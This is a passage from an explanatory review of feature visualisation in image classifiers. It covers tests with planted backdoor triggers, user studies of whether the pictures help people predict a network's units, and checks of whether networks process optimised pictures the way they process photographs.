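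Casper and colleagues separately tested 16 attribution methods on images that already contained the pasted triggers. They measured how well each method's heatmap correlated with the trigger's true position. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the image and records how the answer changes, consistently beat a simple edge detector, though five other methods did slightly better than it on average.

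Denain and Steinhardt's attribution methods identified backdoored images almost perfectly, which seems to contradict this. But their test checked only whether a heatmap differed from a normal network's, and a heatmap can differ greatly without marking the trigger.

### What found the secret faults

In 2023, Casper and colleagues also planted four faults whose triggers they kept secret. A competition the following year invited researchers to identify these triggers by any method, and to beat the 49% record on the other 12 faults. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report the results in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*. The secret triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant.

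The entry most like ordinary feature visualisation was Prototype Generation, by Tagade and Rumbelow. It optimises pixels directly with weak priors and a diversity term. It identified the spoon, the carrot and the chair, but misidentified the potted plant as a Christmas tree. Tagade and Rumbelow had found that maximising the logit tended to hide subtle features such as triggers behind the class's strong features, so they used cosine similarity instead. The problem remained to some extent, and they doubted the method would be practical for finding such faults on a large scale. This supports the explanation that the strong features of the cicada class can hide a fork trigger.

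Two entries identified all four triggers, and both compared the faulty network with a sound one. Yun and others trained an image generator to draw patches that cause the target label without resembling the target class. They also looked for classes that only the faulty network confused with the target. Their entry set the new record on the 12 known faults. The other successful entry, TextCAVs, measures how strongly a logit responds to a concept named in words, then searches for words that affect the faulty network but not the sound one. Someone who suspects a fault in their own training data may not have a sound network for comparison.

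SNAFUE, one of the best methods in 2023, identified only the spoon. The weakest trigger, the chair, worked 17.6% of the time, but four of the five entries found it. A fault's strength is therefore a poor guide to how easy it is to find. Style triggers remained hard to find, and the organisers were unsure whether the methods had failed to show them or people couldn't recognise them.

Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024), in *TextCAVs*, also planted a more realistic fault in a network that reads chest X-rays. They removed from the training data every patient who had atelectasis (a collapsed lung) but no support device, such as a tube or a pacemaker, so every remaining patient with atelectasis had a device. They then ranked sentences from medical reports by their effect on the "atelectasis" logit. For the faulty network, 44 of the top 50 sentences were about support devices, compared with 13 for a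 network trained on the full data.

The faulty network also shows how a biased test can hide a problem. The researchers measured how well each network separated patients with atelectasis from those without it, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The faulty network scored 0.68 on the ordinary test set and 0.81 on one with the same bias as its training data. The sound network scored 0.73 on the ordinary test set, so a developer with only the biased test set might have thought the faulty network was better. Still, the 13 sentences about devices for the sound network would be hard to interpret on their own, because Nicolson and colleagues could not tell whether irrelevant sentences came from the network or from noise in the method.

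### Planted faults in 2025 and 2026

A test can also vary the strength of the fault. *Hide and Seek* (2026) describes 11 classifiers for each of two datasets, the first trained with a coloured block in 0% of the photographs, the next in 10%, and so on up to 100%. Each class had its own block colour. The difference between a classifier's accuracy with and without the blocks shows how much it relies on them. A good method should reflect increases in this reliance.

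One of the methods was TCAV, which uses example images of a concept to estimate how sensitive a class is to it. TextCAVs builds on this method. TCAV's average score over a fixed set of real concepts did not correlate significantly with the classifiers' reliance on the blocks (0.27 on one dataset and −0.42 on the other). With only 11 classifiers, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.6 to be significant, so the test could have missed a moderate relationship. But for a useful measure, the correlation should at least have the same sign on both datasets.

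Researchers have also used activation maximisation to detect faults without anyone having to interpret a picture. *No Trust Issues Here* (2025) describes a contest entry that looks for backdoors in an 18-layer network. The method starts from the activations that real photographs produce in an early layer, then alters them to make the network as confident as possible in each class in turn. An unusually high score for one class suggests a backdoor but doesn't reveal what the trigger looks like.

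Other recent work still produces images or descriptions. *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* (2025) reconstructs training data from classifiers with planted shortcuts to compare how prone different architectures are to storing the shortcut instead of the object. Carnemolla and colleagues tested DEXTER on datasets with known spurious cues, such as Waterbirds, and report that it found both spurious features and features of the object.

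### Removing connections that one image does not use

In *SPADE*, a method from 2023, a program temporarily simplifies the network before making a picture. Soltani Moakhar, Iofinova and colleagues (2023), in *SPADE*, start with one photograph and create variations of it by cropping it, changing its colours and covering parts of it. For each layer, the program then looks for a set of weights W, most of them zero, that minimises

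‖WX − Y‖²

where X holds the layer's inputs for these variations and Y holds its original outputs. The connections that remain are the ones the network needs for this photograph, and the program makes the visualisation from the simplified network.

This could solve the problem of the unit max(4d, 3a), which responds to either a dumbbell or an arm. If the photograph shows only an arm, the connection for dumbbells contributes nothing, so the program can remove it. Every useful starting point then leads to an arm. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues showed the same effect with a small network that recognises points inside either of two circles. Ordinary visualisation always ended up near the centre of the larger circle. After they simplified the network for a point in the smaller circle, the visualisation ended up in that circle instead.

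They also tested the method on planted faults, using emoji patches like those of Casper and colleagues. For ten attribution methods, they measured how often a random pixel in the patch ranked above a random pixel elsewhere. The average rose from 91.0% to 96.6% with SPADE. Because most of an image lies outside the patch, even 91.0% is a weaker result than it seems next to the earlier comparison with an edge detector. In the 2023 tests, a patch covered 4,096 pixels and the rest of the image 46,080. At those sizes, a score of 91.0% would mean that about 4,100 outside pixels rank above a typical patch pixel, as many as the patch contains. At 96.6%, about 1,600 would.

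An experiment with 24 volunteers compared visualisations of an ordinary ResNet50 made with and without SPADE. It used 100 photographs that the network had misclassified, each with two regions marked, one for the correct class and one for the class the network had chosen. The volunteers saw a visualisation of one of the two classes, without its name, and had to say which region it matched. They chose the expected region 56.7% of the time with ordinary visualisations and 69.8% with SPADE, and were undecided 22.9% and 12.6% of the time respectively. Excluding undecided answers, they chose the expected region 73.6% of the time with ordinary visualisations and 79.9% with SPADE.

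This network had no planted fault, so the researchers used an attribution method, Score-CAM, to define the "right" regions. The experiment therefore measures agreement with Score-CAM, which may be wrong. But the researchers ran Score-CAM on the full network, so the improvement suggests that pictures from the simplified network also apply to the original.

SPADE is most useful for explaining a mistake someone has already found. When a network labelled a photograph of a matchstick "lighter", the ordinary class picture gave no useful clue, but the SPADE picture showed the heads of matches. Someone who hadn't seen the mistake wouldn't have known to start from a matchstick. The most precise version takes over 16 minutes per photograph, although a faster one takes about 23 seconds, or three when it processes many photographs together. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues warn that SPADE may work better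 for some kinds of images than others, and they haven't yet shown that it succeeds by separating the different things a unit responds to.

### Known preferences in a model of the brain

The right answer can also come from outside machine learning. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, applied feature visualisation to TRIBE v2, a model that takes activations from a network trained on video and predicts what a brain scanner would record at about 20,000 points on the human cortex. Neuroscientists already know roughly what many regions respond to. The fusiform face area, for example, responds more to faces than to other objects.

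For each of seven regions, the program maximised

(mean predicted activity in the region) − (mean predicted activity elsewhere) − 0.001‖S‖²

where S holds the amounts of the waves that make up the image. Subtracting the activity elsewhere matters because the predictions for neighbouring regions rise and fall together. Without this term, the program tends to find images that excite many regions at once. Bladon and Bent used no image generator, so a face in the result could not come from a prior learned from photographs.

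Bladon and Bent made five pictures for each region. The pictures for the primary visual cortex, V1, showed small edges, and the patterns grew larger and more organised through V2 and V3 to V4. All five pictures for the face area had facial features. The pictures for MT, a region that responds to motion, had streaks like those in a long-exposure photograph, even though the program optimised only still images. The pictures for a region that responds to places showed mostly parallel lines. Bladon and Bent did not claim that these looked like places, and someone who didn't already know what the region responds to probably wouldn't have guessed it from the pictures.

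The model's predictions were less clear-cut than the pictures. In five of the seven cases, the model predicted that a region's best picture would excite that region more than any of the other six. The exceptions were V2, whose picture had a predicted activity of 0.158 in V1 and 0.138 in V2, and V3, whose picture was predicted to excite V4 more than V3. The researchers note that these early regions are known to have overlapping preferences. A picture may therefore correctly show what excites a region without showing what distinguishes that region from its neighbours.

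Unlike in a test with a planted fault, nobody deliberately put the preferences into this model. If the pictures for the face area had shown no faces, either the visualisation method or the model could have been at fault. The clear successes are easier to interpret, since they suggest that the model has learned something about these regions and that the method can reveal it. But the researchers interpreted the pictures themselves, and they knew which region each one was for.

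The best picture for the face area had a predicted activity of 0.339, about four times that of the one photograph of a face they tried (0.080). Allowing colour raised the activity slightly, to 0.343, but added fine patterns over the face. The picture with the highest activity was not the clearest face, so Bladon and Bent recommend making several pictures and choosing a representative one by eye. Choosing by eye is easy for a region known to respond most to faces, but riskier for a unit when nobody knows what it responds to most.

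## Experiments on whether the pictures help people predict a network

If a picture conveys what a unit detects, someone who has seen it should be able to predict how the unit will respond to new images. To test this, researchers can show a person the picture, ask which of two new images activates the unit more, and run both images through the network to get the right answer. This test does not require planting a fault.

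People can often guess correctly without a picture, so a high score means little by itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, therefore defines the usefulness of an explanation as a difference:

P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation)

If people are right 80% of the time with a picture and 75% without one, the picture has added five percentage points to their accuracy.

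### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested channels from many layers of InceptionV1, using pictures made with the 2017 recipe. For each channel, participants saw nine images that excite it strongly and nine that excite it very little, then chose which of two ImageNet photographs also excites it strongly. To help people do as well as possible, the researchers took one photograph from those with the highest activations in the validation set and the other from those with the lowest.

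Ten people took part in the first experiment. They were right 82% of the time with optimised pictures and 92% with dataset examples, which the researchers had included only as a simple baseline. With no reference images, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. If people guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew it for 64% of the questions with optimised pictures and 84% with dataset examples. Their correct answers were also more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster with dataset examples.

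The gap was wider in a second experiment with 23 people, at 72% against 91%. This experiment also tested showing people only one strongly exciting image, which is how many publications present a unit. They scored 64% with an optimised picture and 73% with a dataset example. By the same calculation, a single optimised picture gave them the answer to only 28% of the questions.

Inexperience doesn't seem to explain the results, since people familiar with convolutional networks did no better than others. It also didn't matter much whether the channels were chosen at random or for their clear pictures, although the groups were too small to rule out a modest difference. Some participants found the optimised pictures exhausting to interpret. Borowski and colleagues were often surprised that people had chosen the right photograph and could not explain how they did it. People may have matched a colour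 or texture without being able to say what the channel detects, so a correct prediction doesn't prove that they understood it.

### Covering part of a photograph

In the two-photograph task, people can choose correctly even when they are wrong about what a unit detects. Suppose a unit responds only to arms, but someone concludes from its picture that it detects dumbbells. That person will choose a photograph of a man lifting a dumbbell over one of a bowl of soup, and will be correct because the man's arms are visible. A better test would change only one part of a photograph.

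In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) used this kind of test, again with InceptionV1. They took a photograph that strongly excites a unit and covered part of it with a plain 90-by-90-pixel square. A program found the position that lowered the activation most and the position that left it highest. Participants saw two copies, one with the square in each position, and had to choose the one that excites the unit more. For example, if the activation were 30 with the square over a dog's head and 98 with it over the grass, the right answer would be the copy that shows the head.

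The researchers compared five groups of 50 crowdworkers, who each answered 18 main questions. One group saw optimised pictures, another saw dataset examples, and a third saw both. A fourth saw dataset examples with everything blurred except the most important patch, and the fifth saw no reference images. The group without reference images was right 60% of the time. The group with optimised pictures was right 68% of the time according to the paper's abstract, or 67% according to its results section. The other three groups scored 66% to 67%, so the alternatives helped almost as much as optimised pictures.

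People can beat chance on this task without knowing anything about the unit, because hiding the main object is more likely to affect the activation than hiding an empty patch of sky. Always choosing the copy that hides less of the main object gives the right answer 63% of the time, as does always choosing the copy in which the square covers the less varied area. People shown optimised pictures do only four or five percentage points better than these rules.

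Carelessness probably doesn't explain the low scores. The researchers excluded participants who failed attention checks, and two of the researchers answered all the questions themselves but scored only one to six points higher. For most units, people scored close to the average, and for one early unit they did clearly worse than chance. They did better when the two copies produced very different activations.

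### Larger and newer networks

Networks newer than InceptionV1 might have units that are easier to understand. A larger network has more units, so it might not use the same one for several unrelated things. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this with the two-photograph task. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units in nine networks. The networks had between 6.8 million and 89 million weights and were trained on between about one million and 400 million images.

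Neither a network's size nor its training data made its units easier to predict. With dataset examples, people scored about 80% on all nine networks, but they did slightly worse on the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, than on InceptionV1. With optimised pictures, scores tended to be lower for networks that were more accurate on ImageNet.

Part of that fall could come from the recipe, which researchers developed mainly on InceptionV1 and which works poorly on newer networks. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the number of steps and the strength of the diversity term for each network, but they could not revisit every choice. They also rejected the published method for visualising vision transformers because they found one of its steps hard to justify, so their comparison of optimised pictures with dataset examples is based on convolutional networks. But the recipe can't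 explain why dataset examples were no more helpful for newer networks.

Photographs from the dataset helped people more than optimised pictures did for every network on which the researchers compared them. One of these was a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes. Its optimised pictures helped people significantly more than those of an ordinary ResNet-50, so clearer pictures do seem to help.

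Collecting answers from hundreds of people is slow, so Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) developed an automatic score for how easy a unit is to interpret. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, they report that the score correlates well with the earlier human results. In a workshop version, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, they also report testing its predictions in a new experiment with people. According to their project page, the score also ranks the networks from the 2023 study much as people's answers did.

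Such a score makes it possible to examine far more units than people could, but it doesn't measure whether a unit detects the right thing. A unit that responds to every bare forearm and nothing else would be easy to predict and should score well, even if the network used it to recognise dumbbells. The researchers also want to use the score to train networks that are easier to interpret, but a network trained this way could have clearer units and still rely on arms to recognise dumbbells.

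Other automatic measures test slightly different things. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) converts a unit's example images into numerical representations of their meaning, then uses these to calculate "clarity", or how easy it is to see a common theme, and "polysemanticity", or whether the examples show several distinct things. It also compares these measures with people's judgements in user studies. For language models, *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes a common procedure in which one model writes a description of a feature and a program scores how well the description predicts the feature's activations. This applies the same idea as the experiments with people, but the explanation is a sentence instead of a picture.

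### User studies of MACO and VITAL

The 2020 and 2021 experiments used the 2017 recipe, so they did not test whether better pictures would help more. Fel and colleagues used a version of the occlusion task to test MACO, which fixes the strength of each wave in the image. They recruited 191 people in September 2023 and analysed the answers of 174, excluding 17 who scored significantly below chance. Each person answered 57 questions, covering 19 ImageNet classes in three networks (VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer). One group saw pictures from the 2017 recipe, one saw MACO pictures with the transparency mask, one saw MACO pictures without it, and one saw no pictures.

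In a pilot with 42 people, the researchers placed the squares as in the 2021 study. Even people who saw no pictures were right 83% of the time, because the less harmful square often covered only background. For the main study, the researchers moved that square to another object or another part of the same object, so that people would need to know more about the unit.

The results are in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of a correct answer. Compared with no pictures, MACO raised the log-odds by 0.69 with the mask and 0.92 without it. Suppose people who saw no pictures were right 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5. Adding 0.92 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.5, so the score rises to about 79%. With the mask, it rises to about 75%. The difference between the two versions was not statistically significant.

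MACO also did significantly better than the 2017 recipe, which did not differ significantly from showing no pictures. The older recipe may still have helped, since the reported differences imply that it raised the log-odds by about 0.26, which would take a score of 60% to about 66%. That is close to the improvement in the 2021 study, so the two results are compatible.

The transformer was the hardest of the three networks to predict. Fel and colleagues conclude that MACO still helps people understand deeper networks while the 2017 recipe does not. However, the reported differences come from a statistical model in which each method helps by the same amount on all three networks. That model fitted the data about as well as one in which the benefit could vary by network, so the study is weak evidence about how much MACO helps with the transformer.

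Görgün and colleagues ran two studies of VITAL, which generates pictures by matching the activations of real photographs. In the first, 58 people rated how well pictures of ten classes matched the class names and how well pictures of ten inner units matched images that strongly excite those units. They also described class pictures in their own words, and a program scored how similar each description was in meaning to the class name. VITAL did best on all three tasks, and its median similarity score on the third was more than 0.2 higher than those of MACO and DeepInversion.

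Like the automatic scores, these tasks measure whether a picture is recognisable, not whether it is faithful to the network, and participants did not have to predict what the network would do. The rating of inner units also favours VITAL, because VITAL adjusts its pictures to match the activations of images that excite the unit, and the raters then judged how closely the pictures resembled such images.

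The second study tested 42 people on the occlusion task with ResNet50. The counts in brackets are based on 42 answers per method for the four classes and 126 for the nine inner units, which is consistent with the percentages.

| Pictures | Correct for classes | Correct for inner units |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 recipe | 90.5% (38) | 87.3% (110) |
| MACO | 92.9% (39) | 88.9% (112) |
| DeepInversion | 100% (42) | – |
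| VITAL | 100% (42) | 95.2% (120) |

VITAL leads MACO by only three answers for classes and eight for inner units. The study reports no results for people who saw no pictures, so its high scores are hard to interpret. In the 2021 study, people scored about 67% with pictures from the 2017 recipe, so these questions were probably much easier. People in the MACO pilot scored almost as high as some of these groups without seeing any pictures.

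None of the human experiments described here used a network from 2025 or later. The VITAL study is from 2025, but it used ResNet50, a 2015 design. In the two-photograph task, dataset examples have helped people more than optimised pictures on networks released up to about 2022. The occlusion comparison between the two covers only InceptionV1.

### Why the tasks give different answers

The scores depend heavily on which images the researchers choose. Suppose, as before, that a dumbbell raises the activation more than an arm does. If one photograph shows both and the other shows neither, even a vague idea that the unit responds to something in a gym is enough to choose correctly. Choosing between a dumbbell alone and an arm alone requires knowing which raises the activation more, while choosing between an arm alone and an empty room requires knowing whether the arm raises it at all. Someone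 looking for a spurious cue needs to know whether the arm has any effect, but tests that use the most extreme photographs seldom include that comparison.

Most photographs activate a given unit weakly or not at all, as with the curve detector. Zimmermann and colleagues found in their 2023 study that people's scores dropped sharply when the two photographs had less extreme activations. The score of about 80% for dataset examples is therefore a poor estimate of how well people would predict a unit's response to ordinary photographs.

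People can also succeed at the two-photograph task by recognising things that merely accompany what the unit detects. The dataset examples and the correct photograph come from the same collection, and both excite the unit strongly. If the examples show dumbbells in people's hands on a gym floor, the correct photograph probably does too, and a person can match the scenes without knowing which part excites the unit. In the occlusion task, both copies show the same scene, so matching scenes no longer helps. This may explain why dataset examples lost the ten-point lead they had in the first experiment.

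A picture made for a whole class may help simply by revealing which class it is. Someone who recognises a peacock in a MACO picture can choose the copy in which the peacock is still visible. The word "peacock" might have helped just as much, but Fel and colleagues did not include a group who saw only the class name. A developer checking a class already knows its name and wants to learn what else affects the logit. A unit inside the network usually has no name, so a picture of what activates it could add more.

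### Whether the experiments undervalue the pictures

Dataset examples show only what the collection contains. If a unit also responds to handwritten words and no photograph in the collection has any, dataset examples can't reveal this, but optimisation might. The experiments couldn't measure this possible advantage of optimised pictures because the test photographs also came from ImageNet. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations are mainly meant to help people understand how units respond to natural images. That is reasonable for photographs like those in ImageNet, but a deployed network may encounter natural images of kinds that its training collection lacked, so a fair test would use photographs from other sources.

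Supporters of optimisation also argue that dataset examples can't separate things that always appear together. If every dumbbell in the collection is in someone's hand, the examples for a dumbbell unit and an arm unit may look the same. Optimisation can in principle draw only the part that excites the unit, so they expect it to show the cause of a unit's response better than photographs do. The 2021 occlusion experiment tested this directly, and people predicted the effect of covering part of a photograph hardly any better with optimised pictures than with dataset examples.

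This is strong evidence that optimised pictures have no large advantage for units chosen at random, but they could still have a small one. Given the margins of error on the two scores, the difference between them is uncertain by about five or six points either way. The square was always the same size, so it could not separate a dog's eye from the surrounding face if it covered both. The researchers also did not look for units whose dataset examples are misleading, which is where optimised pictures should help most. A sharper test would choose units whose examples always show two things together, then remove one of them from new photographs. The multiple-choice study with planted faults came closer to this, but it did not compare the pictures with ordinary dataset examples.

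In the 2021 experiment, showing people five dataset examples and four optimised pictures together helped them no more than showing either kind alone. Pictures made with MACO, a newer method, helped people more than pictures made with the 2017 recipe. But neither the MACO study nor the VITAL study included a group who saw dataset examples, so it is unclear whether the newer pictures would help more than dataset examples do.

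Averages can also hide a rare but valuable discovery. Suppose optimised pictures reveal an unexpected cue in one unit out of 100, raising people's score on that unit from 50% to 100%. Finding that cue might justify the whole inspection, but it would raise the average over all the units by only half a percentage point, which none of these experiments could detect.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* proposes another measure that comes closer to what Mordvintsev and colleagues hoped for in 2015:

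P(error fixed | with explanation) − P(error fixed | no explanation)

The experiments described here measured prediction or recognition. A person could predict a unit's behaviour well and still not notice that the network should not be using that unit. To test whether optimised pictures help people correct faults, researchers could give several teams the same faulty classifier, give the pictures to only some teams, and count how many teams in each group correct the fault.

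## Whether a network processes these pictures as it processes photographs

Optimised pictures may have helped people so little because they activate a network differently from photographs. If a picture and a photograph both raise the "cat" logit, but through different units, then studying the picture reveals little about how the network processes the photograph. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to check this in *Don't trust your eyes*. Photographs of cats share features such as paws, so they should activate some of the same units. A picture that explains how the network recognises cats should activate those units too.

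### Comparing activations layer by layer

Geirhos and colleagues made class pictures from InceptionV1 with the 2017 recipe. They chose the last layer's outputs because each is trained to respond to a known class. No one can be sure which photographs should activate a unit deeper inside the network.

They then compared the activations that two images produce in each layer, using Spearman's rank correlation. This measure puts the units in order from most to least active for each image and calculates how well the two orders agree. For n units with no ties, it is

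ρ = 1 − 6(d₁² + … + dₙ²) / (n(n² − 1))

where each d is the difference between a unit's two ranks. The result is 1 if the orders match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Suppose a layer has five units, for paws, ears, fur, wings and sky. One cat photograph produces activations of 8, 6, 5, 1 and 0, and another produces 5, 9, 4, 0 and 2. Four of the units differ by one place, so the squared differences add up to 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8.

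Ranks are useful here because they ignore the overall strength of the activations. In experiments by Borowski and colleagues, optimised pictures almost always excited a unit about ten times as strongly as photographs did. Multiplying every activation by ten leaves the order unchanged, so extra strength alone would not lower ρ. Borowski and colleagues also tried stopping the optimisation once a picture's activation matched that of photographs, but the results looked no more natural, had much less colour contrast and hardly resembled meaningful features. On ResNet50, however, Görgün and colleagues found that pictures from the 2017 recipe excited a unit more than its 50 strongest photographs in only about 31% of comparisons.

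A correlation is hard to interpret on its own, because photographs of unrelated things also have some features in common. A cat and an aeroplane may both appear against a blue sky. Geirhos and colleagues therefore scaled the results for each layer:

score = (r_picture − r_different) / (r_same − r_different)

Here r_picture is the average correlation between a class picture and photographs of its class, r_same is the average between two photographs of the same class, and r_different is the average between photographs of different classes. If these are 0.32, 0.5 and 0.3, the score is (0.32 − 0.3)/(0.5 − 0.3) = 0.1. A score of 1 means the picture for the cat class resembles a cat photograph as much as another cat photograph does, and a score of 0 means it resembles a cat photograph only as much as a pizza photograph does.

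The score stayed near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of InceptionV1's layers, then rose in the last third. Cosine similarity and ordinary (Pearson) correlation gave the same result. Some rise near the end was expected, because the program directly raises a logit that the network computes from its last layers. Geirhos and colleagues add that similar activations in late layers don't prove that the network produced them in the same way.

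They conclude that feature visualisations do not explain how networks process natural images. They would accept a picture whose edges and textures differ from those in photographs, but they expect the network to process it like a photograph in the middle and later layers, which respond to parts of objects and more complex things. The result is indeed most damaging in the middle layers. In the earliest layers, r_same and r_different could be close because nearly all photographs contain edges and patches of colour, and the scaling could then exaggerate small differences. If r_same were 0.31 and r_different 0.30, a change of 0.01 in r_picture would move the score from 0 to 1.

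The result applies to class pictures made with one recipe from a network designed in 2014. It doesn't undermine the account of the curve detectors, for example, because Cammarata and colleagues also tested those units with photographs and drawn curves.

### Why a good score is not enough

Geirhos and colleagues describe their check as necessary but not sufficient. They compare it with an X-ray, which can reveal a fracture but can't guarantee a normal blood test. Failing the check is a reason to doubt that a picture shows how the network handles photographs, but a picture may pass and still mislead.

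An ordinary photograph of a man lifting a dumbbell would probably score about 1 and also do well on the automatic scores for realism, but it would still be uninformative about his arm. Geirhos and colleagues make the same point about a unit's dataset examples, which would pass the check but could give a false impression of the unit.

A low score can also be misleading when the purpose is to find a spurious cue. A picture for the dumbbell class that showed only a forearm would expose a fault, but it might score poorly because it would not activate many of the units that typical dumbbell photographs activate. The check is therefore better for testing whether a picture represents typical photographs than whether it reveals something the network has learned.

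Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisations to explore a network, not to confirm a conclusion about it. They also recommend combining the pictures with other methods, including dataset examples, and running the check on every new visualisation method. For the dumbbell classifier, the arm in the picture would be a reason to test the network on photographs, but it would not establish what the network had learned.

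Geirhos and colleagues also show that someone with access to a network can change its pictures while leaving its behaviour on photographs essentially unchanged, so the pictures alone are not enough to verify a model supplied by someone else.

### Methods that aim for natural activations

Tagade and Rumbelow (2023) gave an early reply in *Prototype Generation*. Their program begins with noise and adjusts it until the network assigns every class about the same probability. It then raises the logit of the chosen class while penalising large differences between neighbouring pixels. It adjusts pixels directly because Tagade and Rumbelow found that adjusting waves, as in the 2017 recipe, made the pictures less representative of the class. They also tuned the random movements of the image so that the activations it produced in the network were more like those produced by photographs.

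The researchers tested the method on 11 random ImageNet classes, using ResNet-18 and InceptionV1. For each class, they averaged the activations of 100 photographs and compared the pictures with that average. The pictures had an average rank correlation of 0.54 with it, compared with 0.50 for individual photographs of the same class. For the dog breed "Alaskan malamute", their picture from ResNet-18 scored 0.53 and one from the 2017 recipe scored 0.22.

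Tagade and Rumbelow also compared the sizes of the activations, which ranks do not reflect. By this measure, their pictures were closer to the average than individual photographs were in 55 of ResNet-18's 67 layers and 150 of InceptionV1's 223.

This is good evidence that pictures made from noise need not score low. It is weaker evidence that the pictures are trustworthy, because the researchers had tuned the method to do well on the score. For their entry in the 2024 competition on planted faults, they had to stop using the logit as the target because it tended to hide the triggers. A picture can therefore produce activations like those of typical photographs and still omit what an inspector needs to see.

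VITAL, a 2025 method, generates pictures by matching the activations of real photographs, so it optimises something close to what the check measures. Görgün and colleagues mapped the activations of photographs and generated pictures of five dog breeds in the layer just before the logits. Pictures from the 2017 recipe and MACO collapsed to a single point away from all the photographs, while VITAL's fell in the middle of the photographs of the right breeds. DeepInversion's pictures also fell among the right breeds, although a person could hardly recognise a dog in them.

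*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a "plausibility score", which measures how far a visualisation is from photographs of its class in a network's intermediate layers. The work warns that a prior learned from photographs will inevitably improve this score, because the prior forces every picture to look like a natural image. It also says that no single measure is enough to judge a method.

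### Starting from a photograph

Hamblin and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Accentuation*, responded to the failed check by starting from a photograph and keeping the altered image close to it inside the network. DeepDream also starts from a photograph, but without such a limit, strange shapes can spread over the whole image. Feature accentuation maximises

f(τ(x)) − λ‖h(τ(x)) − h(τ(x₀))‖

where x₀ is the original photograph and x is the altered version. f gives the target's activation, and h gives all the activations in an early layer. τ is a random crop with added noise, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The program applies the same τ to both images, so that it compares like with like, and averages the result over 16 random versions at every step. It adjusts waves instead of pixels, as the 2017 recipe does.

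Suppose a change would raise the "cat" logit by 3 and move the early activations a distance of 10 from those of the photograph. If λ is 0.1, the objective rises by 2, so the change is worthwhile. If λ is 1, the objective falls by 7. When λ is too small, the program covers the photograph with invented detail, and when it is too large, the program hardly changes anything. The useful range depends on the network but varies little between photographs, so a user needs to find it only once per network.

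The choice of layer for the penalty also matters. Hamblin and colleagues found that a penalty on pixel differences left faint patterns all over the background. They explain this with three grey images of 100 pixels each: a dark one with every pixel at 0.4, a light one with every pixel at 0.6, and a striped one that alternates between the two values. The dark and light images are a distance of 2 apart, but the striped image is only about 1.4 from either. Stripes are therefore a small change by this measure, although people notice them at once and the early layers respond to them strongly. A penalty on early activations discourages such patterns. A penalty on a very deep layer allows distortions again, because images that look quite different can produce the same deep activations.

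To test whether the network processed these images as it processes photographs, Hamblin and colleagues accentuated 1,751 correctly classified photographs from 50 ImageNet classes, each towards its own class in InceptionV1. They used Pearson correlation to compare each accentuated image's activations with those of photographs from the same class, excluding the one it was made from. With a suitable penalty strength λ, the accentuated images correlated with the photographs more closely on average than the photographs did with one another. Hamblin and colleagues call such images "super-natural". Without the penalty, the activations became more like those of ordinary feature visualisations. With a very strong penalty, the correlations were very high in early layers but lower in later ones.

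An image can score higher than real photographs just by being typical of its class. Suppose the activations for each photograph combine a part shared by the whole class with an unrelated part unique to that photograph, and that the two parts have equal variance. The activations for any two photographs then have a correlation of 0.5, while those for an image with only the shared part have a correlation of about 0.71 with those for each photograph. A visualisation could therefore score higher than any ordinary photograph by exaggerating what the class has in common and suppressing the rest.

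The test also favoured the method. An unaltered photograph would already have scored as well as other photographs, and the penalty keeps the early activations close to where they began. Every photograph started in the right class and moved further towards it. This is a good test of whether the method preserves natural processing, but it leaves out the harder case of accentuating a class that the photograph doesn't belong to. That case matters because the method uses it to explain mistakes.

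### Explaining a mistake, and finding a school bus in an iguana

When a network misclassifies a photograph, accentuating the wrong class may show what caused the error. Hamblin and colleagues describe a photograph of a barber shop that the network labelled as a truck. In the accentuated image, the shop's wrinkled curtain came to resemble the side of a truck. The network also labelled a photograph of archery equipment as a chainsaw. The arrows' orange tips seem to have resembled the saw's handle, and their grey shafts seem to have resembled its blade.

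These explanations are more specific than a heatmap, which could mark the curtain without showing what the network detected there. They are also easy to test on the original photographs. If the curtain caused the first error, covering it should lower the "truck" logit much more than covering an equally large part of the wall. Recolouring the tips of the arrows should similarly lower the "chainsaw" logit.

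Without such a test, an accentuated image can suggest a resemblance that played no part in the network's answer. Hamblin and colleagues demonstrated this with a photograph of an iguana by accentuating the classes whose logits the photograph lowered most, including "school bus". The resulting image had features of a school bus, although the network had detected nothing like one in the original.

Gradient ascent finds changes that would raise a logit, whether or not anything in the photograph was already raising it. For example, if a unit's activation is 4d, where d is the amount of dumbbell in the image, the slope is 4 even when d = 0, so the program adds a dumbbell to a photograph that had none. The new image shows what excites the unit, but not why the unit responded as it did to the original. A photograph that already excites the unit as much as possible will hardly change. The amount of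 change is therefore a poor guide to whether the feature was in the original photograph.

Suppose someone checks a network's training by running the program on a photograph of a dumbbell on a plain floor, and the program adds an arm. This suggests that an arm would raise the "dumbbell" logit. It doesn't mean that the network detected an arm in the original or needed one to recognise the dumbbell.

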